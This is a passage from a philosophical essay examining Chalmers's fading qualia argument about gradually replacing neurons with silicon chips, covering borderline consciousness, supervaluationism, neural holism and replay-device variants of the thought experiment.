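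Block calls the underlying difficulty the methodological puzzle. To find out whether people have experiences that they cannot access, we would need to know whether the brain's machinery for access is part of what makes an experience conscious. But we seem able to discover that only by studying experiences that people can access. Block thinks researchers can get around this problem by looking for the theory that best explains the combined evidence from psychology and neuroscience. In *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher Ian Phillips reviews Block's proposal, along with partial-report and no-report experiments, and concludes that the puzzle remains.

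A large collaboration has since tested two of the main theories of consciousness, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, against each other. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* (2025) describes how the Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of both theories. They registered their predictions, methods and interpretations in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. The findings challenged both theories, and the consortium went on to analyse a second large experiment.

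*We need to explain subjective experience* (Signorelli, Cea and Prentner, 2026) describes a "staunch disagreement" over whether a science of consciousness should explain only objective functions or also the felt character of experience. It also repeats the argument, which favours Chalmers, that if experience and cognition can vary independently, we cannot be certain about our own experience. An opponent can accept this uncertainty and still have good reason to trust his judgments about his experience, just as he trusts his eyesight although he knows about illusions.

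This research makes it hard for Chalmers to present a close match between experience and cognition as an established fact, but it does not give his opponents an established counterexample either. All these experiments study living brains, so even if they clearly supported the workspace theory or one of its rivals, they would not show whether silicon could do the same job.

### Rich or thin experience

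In 2010, Schwitzgebel argued against premise 6 using a more familiar disagreement, about how much people experience at once. Some people say their experience is rich at every moment, with detail across a wide visual field and sounds, touches and other sensations all present together. Others say it is thin, limited to one or a few things at a time. On the thin view, a person absorbed in a book has no experience of his feet in his shoes.

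Schwitzgebel argues that the two sides disagree about more than words and that their experiences don't differ that much, so at least one side must be badly wrong about its own experience. If sane and thoughtful people can make such a large mistake, he sees nothing absurd in Joe making one.

The mistake could happen as it does with a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever we look. Asking the reader whether he can feel his feet may produce the feeling, and he may conclude that it was there all along. Block, who favors the rich-experience interpretation of Sperling's letter experiment, describes a related mistake about reading. Experimenters tracked people's eyes and scrambled all the text except for an area from a few letters to the left of where they were looking to 15 letters to the right. The readers had the impression of a whole page of normal text and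 did not realize that they had built it up from many separate glances.

A defender of premise 6 can reply that these mistakes are partial and correctable, while Joe is wrong about almost everything he experiences and can never find out. The reader in the experiment is right about the words he is looking at, and the experimenters can show him the scrambled page. The person who is wrong about his feet corrects the mistake as soon as he attends to them. Joe can stare at a red uniform for the whole game and will still judge that it looks bright red, even though it looks pale pink to him.

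The reply is less convincing about the general dispute than about these examples. If the thin view is right, people are making a large mistake, because most of the detail they believe they experience at any moment is missing. It is also unclear how anyone could correct this mistake. People cannot check what an unattended experience was like by attending to it, because attending may change it, and careful people still disagree.

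But the coherence premise can survive this if we narrow it. Whether experience is rich or thin is a general question, largely about what happens outside attention, and a person's answer may depend a good deal on theory. It is much simpler to judge that a uniform looks bright red, or that two shades in plain view look different. Chalmers could therefore claim only that a rational person is generally right about the plain features of an experience while attending to it. Neither Schwitzgebel's example nor Dehaene's interpretation of Sperling gives us a healthy person who breaks this rule, since in both cases the mistake concerns things the person is not attending to. The narrower premise is better supported than the original and, if it applies to Joe, still rules him out, because he is constantly wrong about plain features of experiences he is attending to.

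The reply does much less to show that experience and cognition actually go together. People can correct mistakes about their experience because attending to something changes the signals in the brain as well as the experience. When someone attends to his feet, for example, his brain processes information from them differently, and his judgment changes as a result. When Joe attends more closely to the uniform, his signals change only as Dave's would, so Chalmers's description of him already implies that his error is permanent. A permanent error will be very hard to believe for someone who already thinks that attention always reveals how an experience feels, but someone who suspects that silicon weakens experience will expect this error in a subject like Joe.

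## Whether experience must either fade or vanish suddenly

Even if no conscious, rational subject could be as badly wrong as Joe, Chalmers's conclusion follows only if the series from Dave to Robot would have to contain someone like Joe. Chalmers allows only two ways for experience to go missing, gradually or at a single step (premise 3), and he rejects the single step (premise 4). An opponent can therefore accept everything Chalmers believes about self-knowledge and still resist his conclusion by defending a sudden loss or looking for a third way.

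### The case against a sudden loss

If experience stopped at a single step, one neuron would make the difference between a full experience of the basketball game and no experience. Chalmers gives several reasons to find this incredible. Surgeons could swap that neuron and its chip back and forth, and the whole field of experience would switch on and off. The cut-off would be arbitrary, because there seems to be no reason for experience to stop when half the neurons are left rather than a quarter. Surgeons could also replace the crucial neuron in smaller pieces, until replacing just a few molecules would end all experience.

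The blinking adds little to the case. Mogensen thinks it worth taking seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, because nobody experiences anything during them. A patient whose experience the surgeons switched off and on would fail to notice the gaps for the same reason.

The complaint that a sudden cut-off would be arbitrary is also inconclusive. To someone who knew nothing about molecules, it would seem arbitrary that water freezes at 0°C and not at 10°C. A cut-off in the replacement series might likewise have an explanation that nobody has found.

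Chalmers's main reason for doubting that experience would vanish suddenly is that in all the fundamental laws we know of, if one quantity depends on another that varies continuously, the first varies continuously as well. A law under which experience went from vivid to absent when a few molecules changed would be unlike any of them.

If we look closely enough, we find intermediate states in freezing water, which may look like a counterexample because it cools without changing much and then turns to ice. We also find them in a wooden beam that bends a little more under each added load and then snaps. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) discusses freezing water while arguing against a perfectly sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems. Many properties also change together in these cases. Ice will hold up a coin, for example, and a broken beam drops its load. In the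 replacement series, nothing the system does would change at the crucial step, because every system has the same organization. This makes a sudden loss much stranger than freezing, but not stranger than a gradual fade, which would also leave everything the system does unchanged.

### A smooth law with a sudden collapse

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that philosophers too readily assume that only an abrupt cause can have an abrupt effect. They illustrate the point with an imaginary law for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

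dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side of the equation is the rate at which vividness changes over time. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, so it falls as silicon replaces living tissue. L can be negative, and L = 0 does not mean that no neurons are left.

Vividness stays constant wherever the right side equals zero. That is always so at H = 0. To find any other constant levels, we can divide by H, which leaves L + H² − H⁴ = 0, and solve for H²:

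H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

When L is between −0.25 and 0, this gives two levels of vividness. The higher one is stable, meaning that vividness returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower one is a tipping point. Vividness climbs to the stable level if it starts just above the tipping point, and sinks towards zero if it starts just below.

| L | Stable vividness above zero | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
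| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.09 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| −0.16 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | none | none |

As L falls from 0 to −0.25, stable vividness declines from 1 to about 0.71, where it meets the tipping point. Below −0.25 the number under the square root is negative, so zero is the only constant level left. Losing one more neuron can then reduce vividness from about 0.71 to zero, although the equation contains no jump. Mathematicians call this kind of change a bifurcation.

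Chalmers anticipated the idea in a note. He accepts that in some systems a small change in one quantity produces a large change in another. But the second quantity still passes through the values in between, so these cases still involve fading qualia. Mogensen makes the same reply to the equation. H moves continuously from 0.71 towards zero, and without further assumptions we can't say how quickly. He adds that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like theirs.

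Working through the equation strengthens his point about speed. If L stops 0.01 below the threshold, vividness takes about 15 units of the model's time to fall from 0.71 to 0.5. If L stops only 0.0001 below it, the same fall takes about 160 units. One neuron is a tiny part of a brain, so replacing it would take L only slightly past the threshold, and vividness would collapse slowly in the model's time. Throughout the collapse, the patient would go on reporting full vividness, as Joe does.

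Sebastián and Martínez answer that the property that matters is often the stable level, where a system spends most of its time, rather than the short transition between levels. If all the systems in the series existed side by side and had time to settle, one would have a vividness of 0.71 and its neighbour almost none, with no system in between. This is a fair reply to Chalmers's claim that continuous laws cannot produce a discontinuity.

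An opponent who uses the model still faces two problems. First, the last conscious subject in the series has a vividness of 0.71 but reports a vividness of 1, so it is somewhat wrong about its experience, though much less than Joe is. Second, the model makes experience depend on the past. At L = −0.16, a system whose vividness starts above 0.45 settles at 0.89, while one that starts below 0.45 falls towards zero. Two systems with the same neurons, chips and activity could therefore have completely different experiences because of their histories, unless H stands for some further physical property in which they differ. Someone who holds that experience depends on living tissue and its organization has no other reason to accept this dependence on history.

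Brains do seem to go through bifurcations. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (Li, Ilina et al., 2025) models how the brain's electrical activity changes as people fall asleep. But the pattern of activity stays the same between Dave and Robot, so falling asleep is not a precedent for a sudden loss of experience between them.

### A third possibility

Mogensen thinks premise 3 leaves out the possibility that it is indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. No further fact about the man's head would settle the question, because the word "bald" has no precise boundary.

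On this proposal, the early systems in the series determinately have Dave's vivid experience, and those near the end determinately have no experience. For systems in the middle, it is indeterminate whether they have Dave's experience, but determinate that they have no other. Joe, who is in the middle, either sees the same bright red as Dave or sees nothing, and there is no fact about which, so he does not see pale pink or hear a distant rumble.

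The biological view rules out a dimmed experience but not a vivid one. If Dave's experience is a certain pattern of activity across his brain, and any different experience would be a different pattern of brain activity, then a dimmed experience would require a different pattern. The surgeons never change the pattern, because every chip does what its neuron did. They change only the material that carries it. As they replace more neurons, it becomes less clear that the pattern is still a pattern of *brain* activity, since nobody can say exactly how much of an organ must consist of neurons for it to be a brain.

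Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers replace tiny pieces of the bronze with gold, keeping the statue's shape, until no bronze is left. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of Plato or anyone else. Joe's pale pink experience would be like the bronze of Plato, in that there would be no point at which he has it.

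If this is right, Joe is not a conscious subject who is wrong about his experience, and premise 5 is false. He still says that he is having a vivid experience, though it is not determinately true that he is. Mogensen does not find this troubling, because anyone who believes in absent qualia already accepts that Robot makes the same claim falsely. The evidence for the coherence premise comes from subjects who are definitely conscious, and we have no uncontroversial cases of borderline consciousness from which to learn how accurate such subjects should be about their experience.

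### Twenty places to draw the line

Mogensen's first version of the proposal assumes that vague sentences can be neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. Supervaluationism is one theory that allows such gaps. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) ranks it among the best-known accounts of truth for vague language. The theory's central idea is that we could make a vague word precise in many admissible ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

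In the series of 100 stages, suppose there are twenty admissible cut-offs for when a partly silicon organ stops being a brain, at 40 per cent replaced, 41 per cent, and so on up to 59 per cent. Under each cut-off, a system has Dave's experience at every stage before it and no experience from then on. If Joe has had 49 per cent of his neurons replaced, he has the experience under the ten cut-offs from 50 to 59 per cent and lacks it under the ten from 40 to 49 per cent.

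| Per cent replaced | Cut-offs on which the system has Dave's experience | "It has Dave's experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 20 of 20 | True |
| 40 | 19 of 20 | Neither true nor false |
| 45 | 14 of 20 | Neither true nor false |
| 49 | 10 of 20 | Neither true nor false |
| 55 | 4 of 20 | Neither true nor false |
| 58 | 1 of 20 | Neither true nor false |
| 59 | 0 of 20 | False |

Some supervaluationists treat the share of cut-offs on which a sentence is true as its degree of truth. "Joe has Dave's experience" would then be true to degree one half, and the same claim would be slightly less true of each later system. Mogensen says that consciousness therefore degrades gradually in one sense, even though no system has a dimmer experience than Dave's.

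The sentence "Joe is conscious and wrong about how vivid his experience is" is false on all twenty cut-offs. On half of them he has a vivid experience and describes it correctly, and on the other half he has no experience to be wrong about. So it is simply false that Joe is the kind of subject that is implausible according to premise 6.

Sudden loss is harder to deal with. "The system at 49 per cent is the last one with the experience" is true only on the cut-off at 50, so it is not true, and the same goes for every other candidate. In this sense, no step is the one at which experience disappears. But "some system is the last one with the experience" is true on all twenty cut-offs, because each has a last system before it. Supervaluationism therefore makes it true that there is a last conscious system, a consequence Mogensen acknowledges in a note. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox*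 (2017) reports that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore regarded this treatment of "some", and a similar treatment of "or", as one of the theory's main flaws.

Whether a last conscious system implies a jump in nature depends on what experience is. Every admissible way of making "bald" precise lets one hair separate a bald man from a man who is not bald, yet nobody thinks that nature contains a jump at that hair. The number of hairs changes gradually, and baldness is nothing more than having few enough of them. If experience is nothing more than a pattern of brain activity, we can say the same about the last conscious system. On Chalmers's dualist view, however, vagueness in the word "brain" would not by itself make it indeterminate whether a system has experience. The law that connects experience with the physical world would have to be vague too, and a vague law might be as unfamiliar in fundamental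 physics as a law with a jump. People who identify experience with brain activity can therefore give Mogensen's reply, but a dualist who believes that experience arises only from living tissue cannot.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests another way for consciousness to diminish without becoming dimmer. He argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences that are exactly alike, so copying a brain in pain would add to the amount of pain. He then imagines engineers gradually splitting a conscious computer into two identical ones with a sheet of insulation, and argues that the number of experiences can be a fraction in some such cases. Applied to the replacement series, this would mean that Joe's experience is just like Dave's but there is less of it, as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen objects that this does not explain how the series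 ends. If a smaller quantity of experience always keeps the same quality, Robot is conscious too. If the quality stays the same until the last step and then disappears, experience still vanishes suddenly.

### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that it could be indeterminate whether someone is conscious. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, but denies that "this creature is conscious" can be more or less true. If he is right, Mogensen's third possibility is ruled out.

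Simon argues that "conscious" has no borderline cases. He claims that every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, if we learn that a man is five feet ten inches tall, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of ordinary-sized European men. Now suppose someone describes Joe's neurons, chips and signals in complete detail. If zombies are conceivable, this description leaves it conceivable that Joe has no experience at all, so it can't show us that he is a borderline case. Simon argues that descriptions in terms of experience can't show this either.

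The philosopher Michael Tye also thinks that consciousness is sharp, because we cannot conceive of a borderline case. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye sees a paradox in this, because the physical conditions that theorists propose for consciousness all come in degrees, so consciousness should be vague if it is physical. To resolve this, he proposes that the most basic physical things already have a simple form of consciousness, which passes to a larger system when its parts form representations that are ready to guide action. The reviewer replies that it can be vague whether the parts are arranged in this way, so Tye has the same problem as the theories he rejects.

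Schwitzgebel takes the opposite side. He argues there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive and thinks even their supporters would probably have to choose between the other two. He argues against a sharp line by pointing out that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information. It is hard to see why consciousness should begin at one exact degree of sharing.

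A defender of the sharp line might say that consciousness begins with a minimal trace, so very little changes at the boundary. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view, because having one penny is definitely different from having none but makes almost no practical difference. The steady fade in the 100-stage example ends with such a trace. Schwitzgebel doubts that anything as large and complicated as a brain would produce so little experience. If a lizard sees at all, for instance, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot.

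Schwitzgebel grants that we can't imagine what borderline consciousness is like, but thinks it is a mistake to ask us to. A borderline state is by definition not determinately like anything, so if we imagined what it was like, we would be imagining something else. He compares the demand to a child's complaint that nobody can count out an imaginary number of sheep. He replies to Simon that our failure to describe borderline cases may reflect how little we understand consciousness. People in 1500 could refer to gold although they understood little about what made something gold.

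This reply is persuasive if "conscious" is like "gold", a word for something whose nature we have to discover. Simon thinks "conscious" is not such a word, because no physical discovery would let us deduce that something is conscious. This disagreement is close to the older one about whether experience is physical, and the replacement series does not help settle it.

The burden of proof still falls mainly on Chalmers. As Mogensen notes, what counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so anyone who believes consciousness is a form of brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases of consciousness. Chalmers is arguing against that belief, so he cannot simply assume that there are no such cases. The assumption would also cause difficulties for people on his side, because functional organization comes in degrees too, and human ancestors acquired theirs gradually over billions of years.

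### Hidden borders and faint handwriting

Epistemicists reject truth-value gaps. They hold that vague words have sharp borders that we cannot discover. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and an exact neuron whose replacement turns a brain into something else. If having Dave's experience requires a brain, replacing that neuron takes the experience from vivid to absent, which is the sudden loss that premise 4 rules out.

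Mogensen has a fallback for readers who accept this theory or who are uneasy about the supervaluationist's "some system is the last". He imagines repeatedly writing a sentence in pencil that describes someone called Teru as wearing bright yellow socks, pressing a little less each time. The writing gets fainter down the page, but as long as there is a sentence on the line, it describes socks of the same bright yellow. Eventually there is nothing to read, and so no description.

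The marks on the paper are the vehicle, and what they mean is the content. Experiences have content too, since Dave's experience presents the uniforms as bright red. Mogensen suggests that silicon gradually degrades the vehicle of Dave's experience without changing its content. Joe's experience would keep presenting bright red uniforms until the vehicle was too degraded to support any content. A vivid experience would then disappear at one small step, but only at the end of a gradual change. We already know from handwriting that vehicles and contents can be related in this way.

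Joe may still seem to be missing something, because his experience has degraded and he does not notice. Mogensen replies by appealing to weak transparency, the claim that it is at least rare or difficult to be directly aware of features of an experience other than what it presents. The idea goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they end up attending to the blue of the sky and don't discover a second, mental blue. Mogensen doesn't need the stronger claim that nobody can ever be aware of such features. Joe is right about everything his experience presents to him, and if people can notice the other features of their experiences only rarely or with difficulty, it is not surprising that he misses a change in his.

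The comparison makes a sudden loss easier to understand, but it has limits. A reader can see that the writing is getting fainter and that the socks are not, while Joe is supposed to be aware only of the content, so the faintness of the vehicle can't affect how anything seems to him. From his point of view, the last conscious stage is exactly like the first, and replacing one more neuron removes everything. Chalmers could say that this is the jump he objected to, and that a gradual change in something Joe never experiences does not make the jump smaller.

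An epistemicist can answer that every vague word, including "brain", has a hidden jump of this sort. This answer is good if experience is identical to a kind of brain activity, because the jump is then only the point where a word stops applying. It is much weaker if experience is a separate property, because a law of nature would then have to tie experience to that same point. The fallback therefore depends on the same identity claim as the original proposal.

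### Replacing the visual neurons first

So far nothing has depended on the order in which the surgeons replace the neurons. Mogensen raises a difficulty for his own view by supposing that they first replace all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. Joe is now the patient just after this stage. His hearing, sense of smell and headache still depend entirely on living tissue.

A supporter of the biological view might expect Joe to hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. Joe would still insist that he saw bright red uniforms, because he is Dave's functional isomorph. He would resemble a patient with Anton syndrome, except that his brain would function normally. Joe would then be definitely conscious and definitely wrong about a large part of his experience, so the fading qualia argument would work as well as before. Appealing to vagueness would not help the supporter,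 because the loss of every visual neuron is not a borderline case.

Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe would lose only his vision. He appeals to neural holism, the claim that the parts of a conscious brain state are conscious only because they belong to the whole pattern of activity. The activity that carries sound in Dave's brain produces an experience of sound only as part of a pattern that joins sound, sight, smell and pain into one coherent representation. In Joe the whole pattern continues, with silicon carrying its visual part. If the whole still counts as brain activity, Joe has all of Dave's experience, and if it does not, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the whole counts, it is also indeterminate whether Joe has any part of that experience.

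Suppose visual neurons make up 30 per cent of the total. After the surgeons replace these neurons, Joe's organ is still a brain on all twenty cut-offs from 40 to 59, so he determinately has Dave's complete experience, including the bright red. If they instead made up 49 per cent, it would be indeterminate whether he saw, heard or felt anything.

Mogensen explains why it doesn't follow that people blinded by damage to the visual cortex have no experience at all, even though they also lack working visual neurons. Their surviving brain activity forms a coherent pattern that lacks visual information, and this different whole has its own experience. Joe's pattern includes visual information, and the only doubt is whether it involves too much silicon to be a pattern of brain activity.

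Neural holism saves the proposal, but it has consequences that some defenders of the biological view will not want to accept. In the 30 per cent case, chips do all of Joe's visual processing and he sees bright red, so silicon can carry the visual part of an experience as long as enough of the remaining brain is alive. Someone who thinks, with Searle, that experience depends on the special causal powers of neurons will find it strange that the neurons for sound and smell can supply those powers for visual processing done by chips. It is also strange that then replacing the neurons for hearing could end Joe's experience of colour.

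### What holism costs each side

Mogensen argues that neural holism follows from phenomenal holism, a view about experience that has independent support, so he is not assuming it just to deal with the visual neurons. According to phenomenal holism, a person's total experience at a moment is more fundamental than its parts, such as a sound or a pain, which are conscious only because they belong to it. If a total experience is identical to a pattern of activity across the brain, and its parts are identical to parts of that pattern, then those parts of the pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole.

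On Mogensen's version of phenomenal holism, the same headache can continue while everything else in a person's experience changes. He compares the headache to a sound wave that passes from air into water. The wave continues, but at each moment it is only a disturbance in whatever it is passing through.

The main argument for holism is that it explains why experience is unified. At the basketball game, Dave has a single experience that includes a sight, a sound and a headache. We should expect this if the whole comes first. Global workspace theory also fits well with holism, since it ties consciousness to activity that spans the brain.

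Mogensen uses this to present defenders of the fading qualia argument with a dilemma. Chalmers himself accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, and defended it with the philosopher Tim Bayne in 2003, so he is in a poor position to object when his opponents use it. Defenders who reject holism need a reason, and one of the best comes from local theories such as Lamme's recurrent processing theory. But if experience can arise in the visual areas without reaching the parts of the brain that produce reports, it is harder to maintain that conscious subjects are generally right about their experience. Rejecting holism on these grounds would therefore weaken premise 6.

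Chalmers could correctly reply that he is not committed to neural holism, since he accepts holism about experience but not the identity between experiences and brain activity. This does not help him much, because the identity is part of his opponents' view. They need only show that their view, combined with a holism he finds plausible, avoids both fading and sudden loss.

The other side of the dilemma is less secure. Local theories make it likely that people have experiences they cannot report, which is the opposite of Joe's error. Someone could accept this and still hold the narrower coherence premise, which concerns only the plain features of what people attend to. Someone could also reject holism for reasons unrelated to local theories. Mogensen cites one such argument, by Geoffrey Lee (2014), but thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape it.

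His reply also does not work for every opponent of organizational invariance. Block, whom Mogensen considers the most prominent living defender of a biological theory, favours a local account much like Lamme's. On that account, replacing the visual neurons first might well remove Joe's visual experience and leave the rest intact. Block therefore has to maintain that a subject could be wrong about what he sees, since he cannot use indeterminacy to avoid that conclusion.

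## The same reasoning applied to parts that only replay a recording

In the series from Dave to Robot, each chip does what its neuron would have done, both in the actual circumstances and in other circumstances. A different kind of replacement could preserve only what the parts actually do. If it is absurd for experience to fade while behaviour stays the same, experience should survive this replacement too. Critics have used this case to argue that Chalmers's reasoning implies that far too many things are conscious.

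### The replay series

Jacques Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, starts from a brain that has already become an artificial computer, which here means Robot. This is convenient because Chalmers thinks Robot is conscious, and because engineers could return chips, unlike living cells, to exactly the same state. The series runs as follows:

1. Engineers record the output of every chip during one minute at the basketball game, while Robot sees bright red uniforms and has a headache.
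2. They return Robot to its state at the start of the minute and supply the same inputs. Robot goes through the same minute again.
3. They reset Robot and replace one chip with a playback device, which emits the recorded outputs at the recorded times, whatever signals reach it. The other chips receive the same signals as before, so they respond as before.
4. They repeat this with one more playback device each time, until no chips remain.

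Every system in the series produces the same outputs at the same times, including exclamations about the red uniforms. But if the players had worn green, Robot would have said so, while the last system, which is a full replay, would still have exclaimed about red ones.

If the full replay has no experience, then experience either stops at one particular device or fades along the way, as in the silicon series. Someone who finds both outcomes incredible in the silicon series seems bound to find them incredible in the replay case too, and to conclude that the full replay is conscious.

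### Bishop's argument

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop deletes unused parts of a program instead of installing playback devices. He imagines a robot, R1, whose program reproduces the functional organization of a conscious system. R1 looks at a red square throughout and keeps reporting its colour. One by one, Bishop deletes the branches of the program that R1 does not take with this input. No deletion changes the states the robot passes through. Eventually the program is one fixed sequence, and the robot, now called R2, works like a clockwork toy.

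If R1 had experience and R2 did not, some robot between them would stop seeing bright red because Bishop had removed instructions it was never going to use. He finds this implausible and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience.

Bishop then uses a method from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to argue that almost anything can do what R2 does. Suppose a program passes through the states P, Q, R, P, Q, R. If we label a car's milometer readings 1 and 4 as P, 2 and 5 as Q, and 3 and 6 as R, the milometer passes through the same states in the same order as it counts from 1 to 6. Putnam argued that a similar labelling works for any open physical system, such as a rock. Bishop argues that if a robot could be conscious because of its program, rocks would be conscious too, and he takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

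In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) had already answered Putnam by arguing that a labelling of this kind matches only a trace of the program, the states it passes through on one run, whereas a functional organization also includes transitions that never occur. Bishop responds by deleting the unused transitions, arguing that they can't make any difference to experience once the input is fixed.

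Organizational invariance could be true even if the full replay were conscious, because the principle does not rule out conscious systems with a different organization. But Chalmers could no longer say that Robot is conscious because of its organization, since a system without that organization would have the same experience.

Some people might accept that the full replay is conscious because they think the activity itself produces experience. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. They then force the same neurons to repeat the recorded activity, and she presses the button again. Because the equipment now controls each neuron, the connections between neurons no longer affect when they fire. The experimenters could block all the synapses,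 then cut the brain apart and scatter its neurons, without changing the firing. Anyone who thinks firing is enough for experience has to accept that scattered neurons could jointly see green.

### An example with two neurons

A two-neuron example shows what playback devices preserve. Neuron A fires if a light comes on, and neuron B fires if A has just fired. During the recording the light is on, so A fires and then B. In every system in the table below, the light is on and the same firing occurs.

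| What the system consists of | Would A have been silent without the light? | Would B have been silent if A had been? | Would B have been silent without the light? | Does A's firing make B fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two living neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two silicon chips that work like the neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A playback device for A, a living B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
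| A living A, a playback device for B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two playback devices | No | No | No | No |

Silicon chips preserve every fact about what would have happened if things had gone differently. If only A is a playback device, B still depends on A, since B would have stayed silent if A's battery had failed. But B no longer depends on the light, because A would have fired without it. If only B is a playback device, A still responds to the light, but nothing that happens to A affects B. If both are playback devices, A doesn't respond to the light and B doesn't depend on A.

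The losses can grow faster than the number of replacements. Take a chain of ten neurons in which each fires only if the one before it has fired. If we count the light as the start of the chain, there are 55 facts of the form "if this had not happened, that later event would not have happened". Replacing the fifth neuron with a playback device makes 30 of them false. A brain has many parallel routes, so one device would do far less damage there, but the example shows that the damage depends on where the devices go as well as how many there are.

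### Chalmers's reply

In an online reply, Chalmers grants that something like Bishop's gradual change is possible, although he says it isn't obvious how it would work in a system whose states have many parts. He argues that the fading qualia argument doesn't apply to this change, because the argument relies on beliefs staying the same while experience fades. The deletions turn the robot into a "wind-up" system that can carry out only one run, which plausibly destroys its beliefs little by little. If its beliefs and experience disappear together, no robot in the series has to be badly wrong about how vivid its experience is.

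Bishop had tried to block this reply with the example of a broken camera. Suppose R1's camera fails, and the memory that stores its images permanently holds a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it. But its program is unchanged and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be unchanged too, much as when a person hallucinates red. Bishop concludes that a system can lose its sensitivity to input without losing experience.

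Chalmers agrees that a system can be conscious without responding to its surroundings. He compares an ordinary person, a blind person, and a humanoid programmed to go through one particular series of brain states. He finds it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the humanoid is not, because a blind person's thoughts still respond to one another. The robot with the broken camera is like the blind person, because if one of its internal states had been different, later ones would have been too. Bishop's example therefore doesn't show that a system could lose this internal sensitivity and remain conscious.

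This reply is convincing for the full replay. If judgment is understood functionally, Robot counts as judging that a uniform looks red partly because its internal state would have been different if the uniform had looked yellow, and would have led to a different answer to a different question. A playback device has no such dispositions, so the full replay makes no judgments. It isn't rational either, because none of its thoughts would have changed if the evidence for them had changed.

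It is still puzzling that unused dispositions could affect what someone experiences now. Chalmers answers that it is hard to see how any physical property affects consciousness, so the relevant properties might as well include dispositions. But a defender of the biological view can say the same about living tissue. If we don't have to explain why dispositions matter, it is unfair to reject the biological view because nobody can explain why tissue matters.

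### A device that does nothing

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a case that makes the puzzle sharper. Their network has five model neurons and two input nodes. A green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light activates one node and makes only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green, then attached a device that compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and corrected any difference. When they showed the network red, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green, the device was on but injected no current, because there was nothing to correct.

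With the green light, the neurons affected one another exactly as they would have without the device, but no other pattern of activity was possible. If experience depends on what the neurons would have done under other conditions, an idle device could reduce or remove it. Gidon and colleagues regard this as a paradox for the view that consciousness arises from computation.

In his answer to Putnam, Chalmers suggests that an account of organization might set aside extraordinary conditions in the surroundings, and he could reply that a correcting device is one. Gidon and colleagues argue that the device belongs to the system, because showing the network a different light reveals that it can no longer enter some of its states. The disagreement is then about where the system ends, and there may be no natural answer for a device attached to every neuron.

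Another reply is that judgment requires the parts to actually affect one another, whether or not they could have behaved differently. The idle device would then be harmless, and the full replay would still make no judgments, because none of its devices affects any other. But this does not answer Bishop's own version, which deletes only unused branches, so each state R2 passes through can still bring about the next, as it did in R1. To deny that R2 has R1's beliefs, Chalmers has to rely on what the program would have done with a different input.

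### Removing the parts altogether

Mallah, a functionalist, thinks the playback devices are a distraction. He removes parts of the brain without replacing them. Equipment at the edge of the gap supplies the signals that the missing parts would have sent, so the rest works exactly as it would in a whole brain. The remaining piece shrinks as he removes more parts.

He thinks it implausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly during this process, and impossible that it would stay the same, so he concludes that it becomes partial. For example, a person with a whole brain might think "23 plus 45 equals 68, and I didn't need to carry the one". Without the parts that dealt with the units, the remaining brain might think "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_, and I didn't need to carry the one". The tens are as clear as before, but the units are missing. The partial brain doesn't notice the gap, because it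 receives every signal it would have received from the missing parts.

Mallah argues that, for a functionalist, a playback device is equivalent to a missing part because it only supplies signals to its neighbours. The replay series is then a series of ever smaller partial brains, and consciousness can disappear gradually without any colour turning pale. This answers Bishop but creates a problem for Chalmers. If the visual system is missing but the parts that form beliefs about experience remain, the partial brain will be a conscious subject that believes it sees when it does not, and so is wrong about a large part of its experience.

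A defender of the biological view can use the same idea against the original argument. Mallah points out that someone could say only the living part of Joe's brain produces experience, while the silicon merely supplies signals at its edges. Joe's experience would then shrink instead of dimming. He would still be wrong about what was missing, so this doesn't avoid premise 5, but it makes his mistake easier to understand.

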